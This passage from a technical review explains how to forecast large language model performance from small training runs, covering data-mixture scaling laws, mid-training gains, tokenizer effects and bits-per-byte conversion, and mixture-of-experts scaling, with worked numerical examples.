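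Decision accuracy varied widely between tests. Very small models could rank the recipes on ARC-Easy, but on BoolQ almost nothing short of the target run itself was informative. On two coding tests, small models solved too few problems for their scores to be useful, but ranking the recipes by the probability these models gave to correct solutions raised decision accuracy to about 80%. This method did not help on two mathematics tests.

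*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every recipe at a given size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* argues that this is a mistake, because a developer will tune the large run's settings to suit whichever dataset wins. One of its experiments used a model of 125 million parameters to compare a popular web dataset with a version that had more duplicates removed. The original did better at one ordinary learning rate, and the stricter version did better at another that was slightly higher but also ordinary.

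They then repeated the comparison with 23 recipes, tuning the large models separately for each. At usual learning rates, the correlation between the small models' ranking and the true ranking was below 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they trained the small models with much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92. If the recipes' results roughly follow a bell curve, these correlations correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs in the right order. The 78% is close to the 80% in *DataDecide*, so the two studies agree better than the criticism suggests.

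The researchers explain the effect by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the held-out loss by approximately

−η(g_held-out · g_train) + (η²/2)(g_trainᵀ H g_train)

Each g is a gradient, the direction in which the loss on that text rises fastest, and H is the curvature of the held-out loss. The first term measures how far the training text moves the model in a direction that also lowers the held-out loss. The second term depends on the curvature and grows with the square of the learning rate. At usual rates, it can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two datasets. At a very low rate, the second term is negligible, and the researchers found that the ranking from the first term changes little with model size. They recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

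That remedy can help a developer rank data mixtures, but not forecast how capable the resulting model will be. A small model trained at a hundredth of the normal learning rate learns much less than it could, so its loss can't be used as a point on a scaling curve.

*DataDecide* also shows that ranking recipes is a different task from predicting their scores. Its standard two-step fit missed the actual scores at 1 billion parameters by 3.1 points on average, and its best variant missed by 2.6, even though every fit used the right recipe and its largest model had nearly half the target's compute. Forecasts that are all five points too low still rank the recipes perfectly, while quite accurate forecasts may misorder two recipes that differ by one point. Decision accuracy of 80% is therefore little help to a safety team that needs to know whether a model will pass a threshold.

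### Why the best mixture depends on scale

If the best mixture were the same at every size, developers could find it with small models and copy it. The first mixture laws worked at a single scale. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, found that for a fixed model size and training length, the loss on text of type i follows

L_i = c_i + k_i exp(t_i1·r_1 + t_i2·r_2 + …)

Each r is the share of one source in the mixture, and each t measures how that source affects the loss on type i, with a negative t meaning that the source lowers the loss. In one test, the researchers fitted the law to 24 mixtures of code, books and web pages and predicted the loss for 8 others. Their predictions for code were off by 0.04 on average, on losses that varied by more than 1. To choose a mixture for a larger model, they extrapolated the loss of each trial mixture to the larger model's size and training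 length, then fitted the mixture law to the extrapolated values. A model of 1 billion parameters trained on the chosen mixture matched one trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps.

Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, put size and mixture into one formula. They think of a model as having a limited capacity, M, which training divides among different kinds of text so as to reduce the total loss as much as possible. In their experiments, the loss on mathematics fell quickly once models reached a medium size, while the loss on knowledge-rich text fell more slowly until the models were larger. From this picture they derive a law called CAMEL:

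L = C + the sum over all types of text of K_i/(s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

Here s_i is the share of type i in the training data, and β_i sets how fast that type's part of the loss falls as the model grows. If the β values differ between types, the best mixture changes with model size. In an invented example, mathematics text has β = 0.3, knowledge text has β = 0.2, and both have the same K and α = 0.5. The best ratio of knowledge to mathematics is then proportional to M^(0.1/1.5). If an even split is best for a small model, a model 1,000 times larger should get about 61% knowledge and 39% mathematics. The increase in size has reduced the loss on mathematics more than the loss on knowledge, so the larger model gains more from extra knowledge text.

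The fitted law also showed that as models grew, the best share of knowledge data rose and the best shares of mathematics and code fell. Li, Gu and Zhang tested the law on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. They fitted it to models with 12 million to 150 million active parameters, then used it to choose a mixture for a model with 1.2 billion active parameters and 55 billion in total. That model scored an average of 53.2% over seven tests. A mixture optimized on small models and copied without change scored 51.4%, one chosen by the best earlier law that included model size scored 52.6%, and one designed by hand scored 49.6%.

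Ignoring scale therefore lowered scores by about 2 points in this experiment, and possibly by less, because the researchers also used a more efficient plan for choosing their small runs with CAMEL than with its rivals. In *RegMix-D*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) found no sign of such a drop when they varied the size of their proxy models. They used proxies of either 1 million or 120 million parameters to choose mixtures for a model of 1 billion parameters, and the target's average score differed by at most 0.05 points. However, they optimized the loss on a single kind of web text, which left less room for a trade-off between, say, mathematics and knowledge.

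Li, Gu and Zhang also offer a way to keep a loss-to-task curve usable when the mixture changes. Instead of one average loss, their curve takes losses on more than 200 separate held-out sets:

accuracy = C + A/(1 + e^(k_1·L_1 + k_2·L_2 + … + B))

Two models with the same average loss give the method different inputs if one is better at mathematics and the other at general knowledge. The researchers report low errors on all 14 tests they tried. The method needs enough earlier checkpoints to fit the weights, and a new mixture could still contain material that none of the held-out sets covers.

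### Mid-training as a planned change of mixture

The mixture can also change during a run, unlike in the examples so far. Zhao and colleagues changed theirs five times while training a 1-billion-parameter model, which reached an average score of 48.4%, compared with 47.4% for the best fixed mixture. Many developers make one larger change near the end of training, often adding more mathematics and code. The OLMo ladder's forecasts left out this stage, known as mid-training.

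*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that mid-training raised the average score of OLMo 2 7B by 10.6 points and that of OLMo 2 13B by 10.3. After mid-training, the 7B model scored higher than the 13B model had before it. The 7B model's mid-training mixture contained 50 billion tokens, just over 1% of the 4 trillion it had already been trained on. The ladder's average error for these two models was about 4 points, on a different set of tests, so leaving out mid-training would have caused a much larger error than the extrapolation did.

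The gain is not always so large. Covenant-72B is a model of 72 billion parameters that participants trained together over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives its scores before and after a final stage of about 14 billion tokens, which also made up roughly 1% of its training data:

| Test | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5% | 67.1% | +4.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4% | 56.8% | +0.4 |
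| WinoGrande | 75.7% | 75.9% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2% | 80.9% | −0.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4% | 44.0% | −0.4 |
| PIQA | 82.2% | 81.6% | −0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4% | 80.6% | −0.8 |

The average over these seven tests rose by only 0.4 points, and nearly all of the gain came from MMLU. A forecaster who had added OLMo 2's 10 points to Covenant's pretraining scores would have overestimated the average by more than 9 points.

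Within one project, adding a measured gain may work better. The gains for the two OLMo 2 models differed by just 0.3 points, so someone who had measured the gain on the 7B model could have predicted the 13B model's average quite well. But two models of similar size are weak evidence for a rule, and the larger one was mid-trained on more tokens. Developers also can't measure the gain until they have settled on a mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute built a new mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens for OLMo 2's successor. Its researchers tested candidate datasets separately, combined the promising ones, and then judged each combination partly by how well the model did after further training on instructions.

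Marin, the open project that trained the Delphi models, has studied whether the result of mid-training follows a scaling law of its own. For *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, its researchers put models of different sizes through mid-training with several mixtures and learning rates and recorded their final loss on mathematical text. For each combination they fitted

L = E + A/(C/10^18)^α

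where C is the compute that went into the model before mid-training. They fitted the curve to models of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and held back those of 10^21 and 10^22 to test it. A second method extrapolates from the first part of a mid-training run to its end, which is cheaper but works only after the developer has paid for pretraining. Both methods predict loss on mathematical text, so a developer would still need a loss-to-task curve for the new mixture to obtain a test score.

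A follow-up, *Decontaminated Endpoint Scaling Law (Compute Vs Final Loss)*, found that some of the held-out mathematical documents used in the original measurements had near-copies in the training data. The researchers removed these held-out documents in three increasingly strict rounds. In the strictest, they dropped a document if it and a training document shared at least half of the text fragments found in either. The fitted curve bent down more steeply at large compute on the original set than on the filtered one, because bigger models remember more of what they have seen. Mid-training data is especially prone to this problem, since developers choose it to resemble the skills they want to test.

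## Changes of tokenizer

Changing the tokenizer changes what a model learns from, even when the training documents stay the same, because it cuts the text into different tokens. Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units computers use to store text. An English letter takes one byte. The procedure finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in several pieces.

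A larger vocabulary therefore covers the same text in fewer tokens. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, compared tokenizers with vocabularies of about 1,000 to 1 million tokens and found that the number of tokens per character is close to

f(V) = 0.0064 (ln V)² − 0.1581 ln V + 1.2047

where V is the vocabulary size. This works out at about 3.0 characters per token for a vocabulary of 4,000, 3.9 for 32,000 and 4.3 for 128,000.

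Longer tokens raise the loss per token, as in the earlier example of a passage split into 250 or 200 tokens. If the loss rises after a change of tokenizer, this change of units may explain the whole rise, or it may hide a real change in the model.

### Converting to bits per byte

To get bits per byte, a forecaster divides the loss per token by the average length of a token in bytes, and by ln 2, which converts nats, the units of a loss computed with natural logarithms, into bits:

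bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Suppose that a developer's old model and its successor have these results on the same held-out text:

| | Old model and tokenizer | New model and tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.690 |

The loss per token rose by 10%, although the new model predicts the text about 4% better. With the new tokenizer, any loss below 2.30 is an improvement, since 2.00 × 4.6/4.0 = 2.30.

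The mistake can ruin a forecast of task scores. If the S-shaped curve from the earlier worked example has its midpoint at 2.00, the old model scores 62.5%. Entering 2.20 for the new model gives a forecast of 26%, barely better than guessing. Converted to the old tokenizer's units, the new model's loss is 2.20 × 4.0/4.6, or 1.91, which gives a forecast of 89%. This assumes that the curve does not move, which is roughly what Mayilvahanan and colleagues found when they changed only the tokenizer. The OLMo ladder avoided the problem because its task loss was already per byte.

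The number of bytes per token has to come from the same held-out text as the loss, because it varies with the kind of text. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells an AI website builder, gives token counts for a single file of program code with 2,888 characters:

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|
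| OpenAI's GPT-5.x models (o200k) | 681 | 4.2 |
| Anthropic's Claude, previous | 898 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's Claude, newest | 1,178 | 2.5 |

On English prose, the gap between the first and last of these was about 1.4-fold instead of 1.73-fold. One file is only an illustration, but it shows that the error can also make a model look better than it is. If two models both needed 0.5 bits per byte for this file, their losses would be 1.11 nats per token with Anthropic's previous tokenizer and 0.85 with its newest. A forecaster who plotted those losses on one curve would see a large improvement, even though both models predict the file equally well.

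Dividing the loss by bytes only partly solves the problem, and using one vocabulary throughout is better, according to *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that measures loss on 546 kinds of English text and code. One difficulty is that a model could split the same word in several ways, for example as one token or as two shorter ones. The word's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these splits, but the usual calculation counts only the tokenizer's standard one, so it slightly overstates the loss.

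The amount of context also changes. *Paloma* splits documents that exceed a model's maximum input length. If that length is 2,048 tokens, each full piece holds about 8,200 bytes with the old tokenizer in the example and 9,400 with the new one. The new model can therefore use more preceding text, and its bits per byte can improve for that reason alone. When comparing two generations of models, these effects are small next to a 15% error from mismatched units, but they could change which tokenizer scores better when the results are close.

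### The best vocabulary grows with the model

Choosing a vocabulary also changes how efficiently a model learns, and no conversion removes that effect. Tao and colleagues write the compute of a training run as

C ≈ 6(N_nv + Vd) × H × f(V)

N_nv is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, d is the number of parameters the network needs for each vocabulary entry, and H is the number of characters in the training text. As the vocabulary size V grows, the number of tokens per character, f(V), falls, so the model gets through the same text in fewer steps. But each step takes more compute because of the extra Vd parameters, and the rarest tokens appear too seldom for the model to learn them well. An intermediate vocabulary size is therefore best.

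Tao and colleagues trained six groups of models with 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters, varying the vocabulary from 4,000 to 96,000 tokens within each group. They measured loss by how much better a model predicts each token than a baseline that uses only the token's frequency. In practice, this measure agrees well with loss per character. When they compared models at equal compute C, the best number of vocabulary parameters grew as C^0.42, and the best number of other parameters as C^0.50.

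For a target run with 1,000 times the compute of a proxy run, these exponents imply 18 times as many vocabulary parameters and 32 times as many others. Part of the 18-fold increase comes from d, because bigger networks are also wider. If d grows as the cube root of the other parameters, it roughly triples, and the vocabulary itself should grow about 5.8-fold. A developer who found that 32,000 tokens worked best in the proxy runs would then need about 184,000 in the target run. Copying the proxy runs' tokenizer keeps the recipe constant, as a forecast requires, but gives the large model a vocabulary too small for it. By the same method, Tao and colleagues calculate that Meta's Llama 2 70B should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens instead of its actual 32,000.

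"Scaling Laws with Vocabulary" tested the effect of vocabulary size directly on models of 3 billion parameters. With the same 2.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, raising the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens raised the score on ARC-Challenge from 29.1% to 32.0%. This 2.9-point gain is close to the average error of the OLMo ladder, yet few people would think of such a modest change as a new recipe. The exact size of the gain is unreliable, because ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions. A score near 30% therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such scores is even less certain. The general result is more reliable, because the recommended vocabularies consistently beat commonly used ones in short, compute-optimal and long training runs.

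A later paper, *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), examined a wide range of compute budgets and average token lengths and found that a larger vocabulary helps less at larger scales. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the best vocabulary size can keep growing while the penalty for missing it shrinks. The compute multiplier of a new tokenizer is therefore probably not constant. A forecaster who measured the tokenizer's benefit in small runs and applied it in full to the target would forecast too high.

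*Compute Optimal Tokenization* also restates the Chinchilla rule in bytes. For English, the best amount of training data is about 60 bytes per parameter, which is 15 tokens at 4.0 bytes per token but 13 at 4.6. A developer who switches from 4.0 to 4.6 bytes per token, as in the example, and keeps to 20 tokens per parameter will unintentionally train on 15% more text per parameter.

Entering the new tokenizer's token count for the same text into a scaling law fitted with the old tokenizer causes only a small error. In the refitted Chinchilla law, 13% fewer tokens would raise the predicted loss of the 70B model by about 0.004. Confusing loss per old token with loss per new token would cause an error of about 0.30.

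Some researchers want to do without a fixed tokenizer. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* (2026) describes hierarchical networks that read raw bytes and learn how to group them, first into pieces about the size of words and then into phrases. Cartesia reports that one of these networks matched an open 3-billion-parameter transformer with a tenth of the compute and data. A forecast that missed such a large efficiency gain would be far off, but only part of the gain can come from dropping the tokenizer, because the two models also had different architectures.

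### Digits and program code

Two models with equal bits per byte can still differ on particular tasks, such as arithmetic, because their tokenizers split the text differently. Suppose a tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. It splits 9999 into 999 and 9, and 10000 into 100 and 00. The last token covers one digit in the first number and two in the second, so to add the numbers, the model has to work out which digits inside each token belong in the same column. A tokenizer that gives every digit its own token, or groups digits from the right, avoids most of this work.

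In program code, a line nested four levels deep may begin with 16 spaces, which one tokenizer might encode as 16 tokens and another as one. The spaces are easy to predict, so they hardly affect the total loss or the bits per byte. But the first tokenizer's extra tokens lower the average loss per token and fill the model's context window with almost no information. A model with the second tokenizer can take in more of a long program at once, which could help it on tasks that involve several files.

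Average loss is a poor way to detect either effect. Suppose the answers to calculations make up one byte in 10,000 of the held-out text, and a new tokenizer cuts the model's loss on those bytes from 1.0 bits to 0.5. Average loss falls by 0.00005 bits per byte, far less than the difference between two runs with different random initializations. In *Paloma*, too, a small number of very common tokens accounted for most of the measured loss.

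The finding that a tokenizer barely shifts the loss-to-task curve rests mostly on tests of general knowledge and common sense, so it doesn't rule such effects out. A developer who expects a tokenizer to help with arithmetic can measure the loss on worked solutions alone, in proxy runs with the old and new tokenizers. Forecasting the score from that loss is harder, because small models often solve almost no mathematics problems with either tokenizer.

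### The doubt about OpenAI's loss series

OpenAI has published a series of losses for its own models, beginning with GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. In November 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) passed on a concern about units, namely that the figures may not be corrected for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o.

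Mowshowitz leaves the question open. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) describes the measure in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the ordinary average over tokens. If that is right, and OpenAI made no further adjustment, the losses of the models before and after the switch are in different units.

The size of this effect would depend on how differently the two tokenizers split the held-out text, which is code from OpenAI's own codebase. Tao and colleagues' formula suggests that doubling a vocabulary from 100,000 to 200,000 makes tokens about 2% longer. At an illustrative loss of 1.0 nats per token, that would raise the later models' losses by about 0.02. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the published loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, so the switch could have hidden most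 of a year's progress at that rate. This estimate is rough because the formula describes general text, and the two tokenizers may differ on code by more or less than their vocabulary sizes suggest.

An uncorrected series would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was. This matters for Mowshowitz's observation that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss despite being almost three years apart. It matters much less for the faster decline that Cotra and colleagues date from February 2026, because OpenAI had switched to o200k long before then, and Playcode's count lists the GPT-5.x models under that tokenizer. A tokenizer change could have created the appearance of that decline only if OpenAI had adopted a new tokenizer in 2026 that cut code into shorter pieces.

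Researchers who compare models from several developers need a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and adjusted those losses for differences in tokenizer. The adjusted losses and release dates together accounted for 90% of the variation in a general index of capability.

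The units would matter even more if developers agreed to limit the loss itself to slow AI development. Suppose no model were allowed a loss below 2.10 nats per token. In the example with two tokenizers, this rule would forbid the weaker model, with a loss of 2.00, and allow the stronger one, with 2.20. A limit of 0.70 bits per byte on the same text would correctly forbid the stronger model and allow the weaker one. But developers could still evade this limit by manipulating the loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing that letter, however capable the model is otherwise.

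## Changes of architecture: from dense networks to mixture-of-experts

Most of the forecasts described so far concern dense networks, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture, in which only some parameters are active for each token. Forecasting an MoE model from dense proxy runs creates a problem that a new tokenizer or data mixture does not, because N in the scaling law can mean either the total number of parameters or the much smaller number active for each token.

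### How a mixture-of-experts layer routes tokens

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. An MoE model replaces most feed-forward layers with a collection of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that chooses a few experts for each token. The router starts from x, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. It multiplies x by a learned matrix to get a score s_i for each expert, keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and converts those scores into weights that add up to 1:

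g_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over the k chosen experts)

The layer's output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs:

y = sum of g_i × expert_i(x)

With k = 2 and scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the two experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The model does not run the other experts on that token.

Routers can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss. Many models also have shared experts, which process every token. Marin 535B-A23B, which finished pretraining in November 2026, has two shared experts per layer and routes each token to 8 of 384 others (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active for any one token.

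### Total or active parameters

Training compute depends on the active parameters, N_a, so the usual estimate becomes C = 6N_aD. The idle experts still take up memory and store what they learned from other tokens. A law fitted to dense models can't be used to determine whether the active or total parameter count is the right input, because the two are equal in those models.

Two models from Ant Group's Ling team show how much the choice of N matters. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an MoE with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. Their final training losses differed by only about 0.01. The table shows the loss that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for each possible N at a trillion tokens.

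| Value entered for N | Parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| The MoE's active parameters | 0.85 billion | 2.28 |
| The MoE's total parameters | 17.5 billion | 2.03 |
| The dense model that it matched | 6.1 billion | 2.09 |

The Chinchilla constants come from other training data, so only the differences between the rows are meaningful. The forecast loss is 0.19 too high with active parameters and 0.06 too low with total parameters. If the steep S-shaped curve from the earlier worked example had its midpoint at a loss of 2.09, the model would score 62.5%, but the forecast would be 27% with active parameters and 82% with total parameters.

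### A law with sparsity and granularity

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models to find out how the design of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model determines its equivalent dense size. They predict the MoE's compute multiplier over a dense network, which they call efficiency leverage.

Their law has three inputs. A is the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token, so a smaller A means a sparser model. G is the granularity, which is twice the width of the model divided by the width of one expert. Raising it means using more, smaller experts for the same amount of computation. C is the training compute. With the fitted constants, the multiplier is

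m = (A + 0.0163)^p

p = 1.23 − 0.0761 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.0167 (log₂G)²

The published version has one more constant, which is so large that it has no practical effect. The formula reproduces the paper's own predictions with base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 logarithms for granularity. For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and C = 10^22 FLOPs, p is −0.649 and the multiplier is 0.0473^(−0.649), or 7.2.

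The table applies the law to other cases, all with G = 12.

| Share of experts active | 10^18 FLOPs | 10^20 FLOPs | 10^22 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 3.1% | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.8% | 3.6 | 6.3 | 11.2 |

The gain grows with both sparsity and compute. At an activation ratio of 3.1%, it grows roughly as C^0.1, the same rate as in the earlier invented example of a hidden change of slope. A developer who measured a multiplier of 2.9 at 10^18 FLOPs and assumed it would be the same at 10^22 would underestimate the gain at the larger scale by a factor of 2.5. In the invented example, missing a factor of 2.5 made the forecast score 8 points too low.

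Granularity (G) has a smaller but not negligible effect. At 10^22 FLOPs and an activation ratio of 3.1%, the multiplier is 5.3 for G = 2 and peaks at about G = 11. Two MoEs with the same total and active parameters can therefore need different forecasts if one has a few large experts and the other has many small ones.

The last column lies well beyond the data, because the main experiments stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. The Ling team tested the prediction with the 17.5-billion-parameter model, which had an activation ratio of 3.4%. The model matched a dense model with about seven times its active parameters, as predicted. This is good evidence for that one design, but the other rows are less certain because the researchers mostly varied one feature at a time and assumed that the effects were largely independent.

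### Whether the gain grows with scale

Clark and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that the advantage of MoE models shrinks beyond a certain size. They trained all their models on the same amount of data. Tian and colleagues argue that this put the MoE models at a disadvantage, because the best MoE model for a given compute budget is smaller than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. When Tian and colleagues increased the data with the compute budget, the advantage kept growing.

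Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, seem to report a third result. They added sparsity to the Chinchilla formula:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

In the formula, N is the total number of parameters and S is the share of experts that stay idle. The researchers found that sparser models had a lower loss at every compute budget, and that the reduction was about the same size at each.

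A constant reduction in loss is equivalent to a compute multiplier that grows with scale. Suppose that sparsity always lowers the loss by 0.05. In the refitted Chinchilla law, a dense model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.71, and lowering it by 0.05 would take 1.5 times the compute. The 70-billion-parameter model has a reducible loss of only 0.16, so the same reduction would take almost nine times the compute. Abnar and colleagues therefore agree with the Ling team about the direction of the effect.

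*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refitted the same formula with a different definition of sparsity and predicted the loss of held-out models to within half a percent. It, too, found that sparser models did better at every budget tested. The form of the law is less settled. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), the exponents of both model size and data depend on the number of experts, so adding experts can change the slope. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines when adding experts mainly changes the constants rather than the slope.

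The best sparsity can also depend on scale. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models were always better when memory was unlimited, but that with a fixed total number of parameters, the best model became denser as the compute budget grew. A developer with limited memory who copies the best sparsity from small runs could therefore make the target run too sparse.

### Recall and reasoning at equal loss

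Sparsity may also move the loss-to-task curve. Several studies suggest that extra experts help a model recall facts more than they help it reason.

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) begins with a proof about one-layer networks. An MoE needs a certain minimum width to decide whether a two-step path connects two points in a graph, however many experts it has. But an MoE with enough experts needs far fewer active parameters than a dense model to memorize arbitrary examples.

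They then trained small models on two artificial tasks. The first was to memorize a phone book of up to 3 million names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could learn depended on its total parameters, and an MoE with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many parameters. The second task was to find the shortest path between two points in graphs the model had not seen before. Extra experts helped little on this task, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

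Jelassi and colleagues trained dense and MoE language models on about 65 billion tokens. The MoE models used two experts per token, and most had 8 to 64 experts in total. With the same total number of parameters, the MoE models roughly matched the dense ones on world knowledge but did worse on common sense and mathematics. That comparison is useful for choosing a design, but a forecaster needs to compare models with equal loss. At equal loss, the MoE models were better on world knowledge and about the same on the other tests. A curve fitted to dense models to predict task scores from loss would therefore underestimate an MoE model's world knowledge and be roughly right about its common sense and mathematics.

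Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained models with 8 to 256 experts, of which 2 to 16 were active, on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. With the width and the number of active experts fixed, adding experts always lowered the training loss. As the training loss fell, scores improved on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and a harder version of it, the models' loss on the correct answers fell at first, then rose again. At the same training loss, models with more active experts solved more of the mathematics problems. These results suggest that a curve fitted to dense models would correctly predict a sparse model's recall but overestimate its reasoning.

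The decline in reasoning persisted when the researchers removed GSM8K problems and synthetic variants of them from the training data, when they trained the models further with reinforcement learning, and when they took the most common of 128 answers from each model. Two coding tests showed a similar pattern, in which sparser models did better with few active parameters and denser models did better with many.

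In both studies, sparsity favours recall over reasoning, but the results differ on whether recall or reasoning departs from the dense curve. The choice of held-out text may explain this. Jelassi and colleagues trained separate models on general text and on mathematics and measured each model's loss on text like its own training data, so they compared mathematics scores at equal loss on mathematical text. Nakamura and colleagues measured loss on one broad mixture. A sparse model that is unusually good at recalling facts can match a denser model's average loss on such a mixture while being worse at mathematics. Similarly, Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the held-out text from C4 to code reversed their ranking of two datasets. Measuring loss on text close to the task would probably remove part of the discrepancy.

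### How far the pattern extends to larger models

The decline that Nakamura and colleagues saw may partly reflect a shortage of data. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for their 125 billion tokens. Their sparsest models were larger, so each expert saw little text. The researchers expect that with more data, the best model for reasoning could be sparser. Marin 535B-A23B was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or 34 per total parameter, and the Ling model on 57 per parameter.

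Small proxy runs could still be affected. A scaled-down copy of Marin's design, trained at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per active parameter, would get less than one token per total parameter. Its mathematics ability at a given loss might therefore poorly predict the target model's ability at the same loss.

The Ling team's two models can be compared more directly. They were trained on the same data and reached almost the same loss, but one has seven times as many active parameters as the other. The table gives their scores on some of the tests.

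| Test | What it tests | Dense, 6.1B | MoE, 0.85B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 48.0 | 35.7 |
| Multi-LogiEval | Logical deduction | 55.6 | 61.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval-Plus | Writing code | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| MMLU | Academic exam questions | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 63.6 | 60.6 |
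| Average of all tests | | 44.0 | 45.5 |

A forecaster who assumed that equal loss meant equal scores would have been off by only 1.5 points on the MoE's average, but by 12 on BBH and 16 on HumanEval-Plus. Some of this error is noise, since HumanEval-Plus has only 164 problems. More importantly, the MoE did better on some reasoning tests and worse on others. If reasoning depended mainly on active parameters, the MoE should have done much worse on MATH and Multi-LogiEval, yet it did better on both.

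Chen and colleagues also found that extra experts can improve reasoning at equal training compute. At 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, MoE models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion parameters, both overall and on the average of BBH and GSM8K, as long as they had at least eight times as many experts as they used for each token. This is consistent with the findings at equal loss, because sparser models reach a lower loss for the same compute. They can therefore gain reasoning ability, but less than a forecaster would expect from a curve fitted to dense models.

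Another experiment by Chen and colleagues fits the idea that recall needs stored parameters while reasoning needs computation. They trained a "looped" MoE, which sends each token through the same middle layers several times, and compared it with an ordinary MoE about twice its size. With five passes, the looped model scored close to the larger one on the reasoning benchmarks BBH (31.8% vs. 29.8%) and GSM8K (41.2% vs. 42.9%), but well below it on TriviaQA, which tests recall (27.0% vs. 39.8%). The larger model was also trained on twice as many tokens, which may account for part of the gap in recall.

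### Why other comparisons found little effect of architecture

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that architecture barely affects the loss-to-task curve, which seems to conflict with these results, but they compared Llama with Mamba, and both are dense. Switching between those two changes how a model combines information from different tokens, but a single parameter count still determines both how much the model can store and how much it computes. In an MoE model, storage depends on the total number of parameters, while computation depends on the number active for each token.

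The findings also agree on the tests that several studies used. On HellaSwag, scores follow the loss whether the model is Llama or Mamba, and Nakamura and colleagues found the same at different levels of sparsity. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity did not change the relation between loss and scores on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but sparser models did worse at equal loss on reading comprehension. So a developer who moves from dense to MoE can probably keep the old loss-to-task curves for common-sense tests, but needs new ones for mathematics, code, reading comprehension and factual recall.

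### Small and large versions of one design

Fitting new curves to small MoE models avoids many of these errors if the small models are similar enough to the target. Developers do not always keep sparsity fixed within a model family. The three models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) have 6 billion, 26 billion and 400 billion parameters, of which 1 billion, 3 billion and 13 billion are active. The active share falls from 17% to 12% to 3%. Forecasting the largest model from the two smaller ones would mix the effects of scale and sparsity. In the Ling law, a similar drop in the activation ratio, from 12.5% to 3.1%, doubles the compute multiplier at 10^22 FLOPs.

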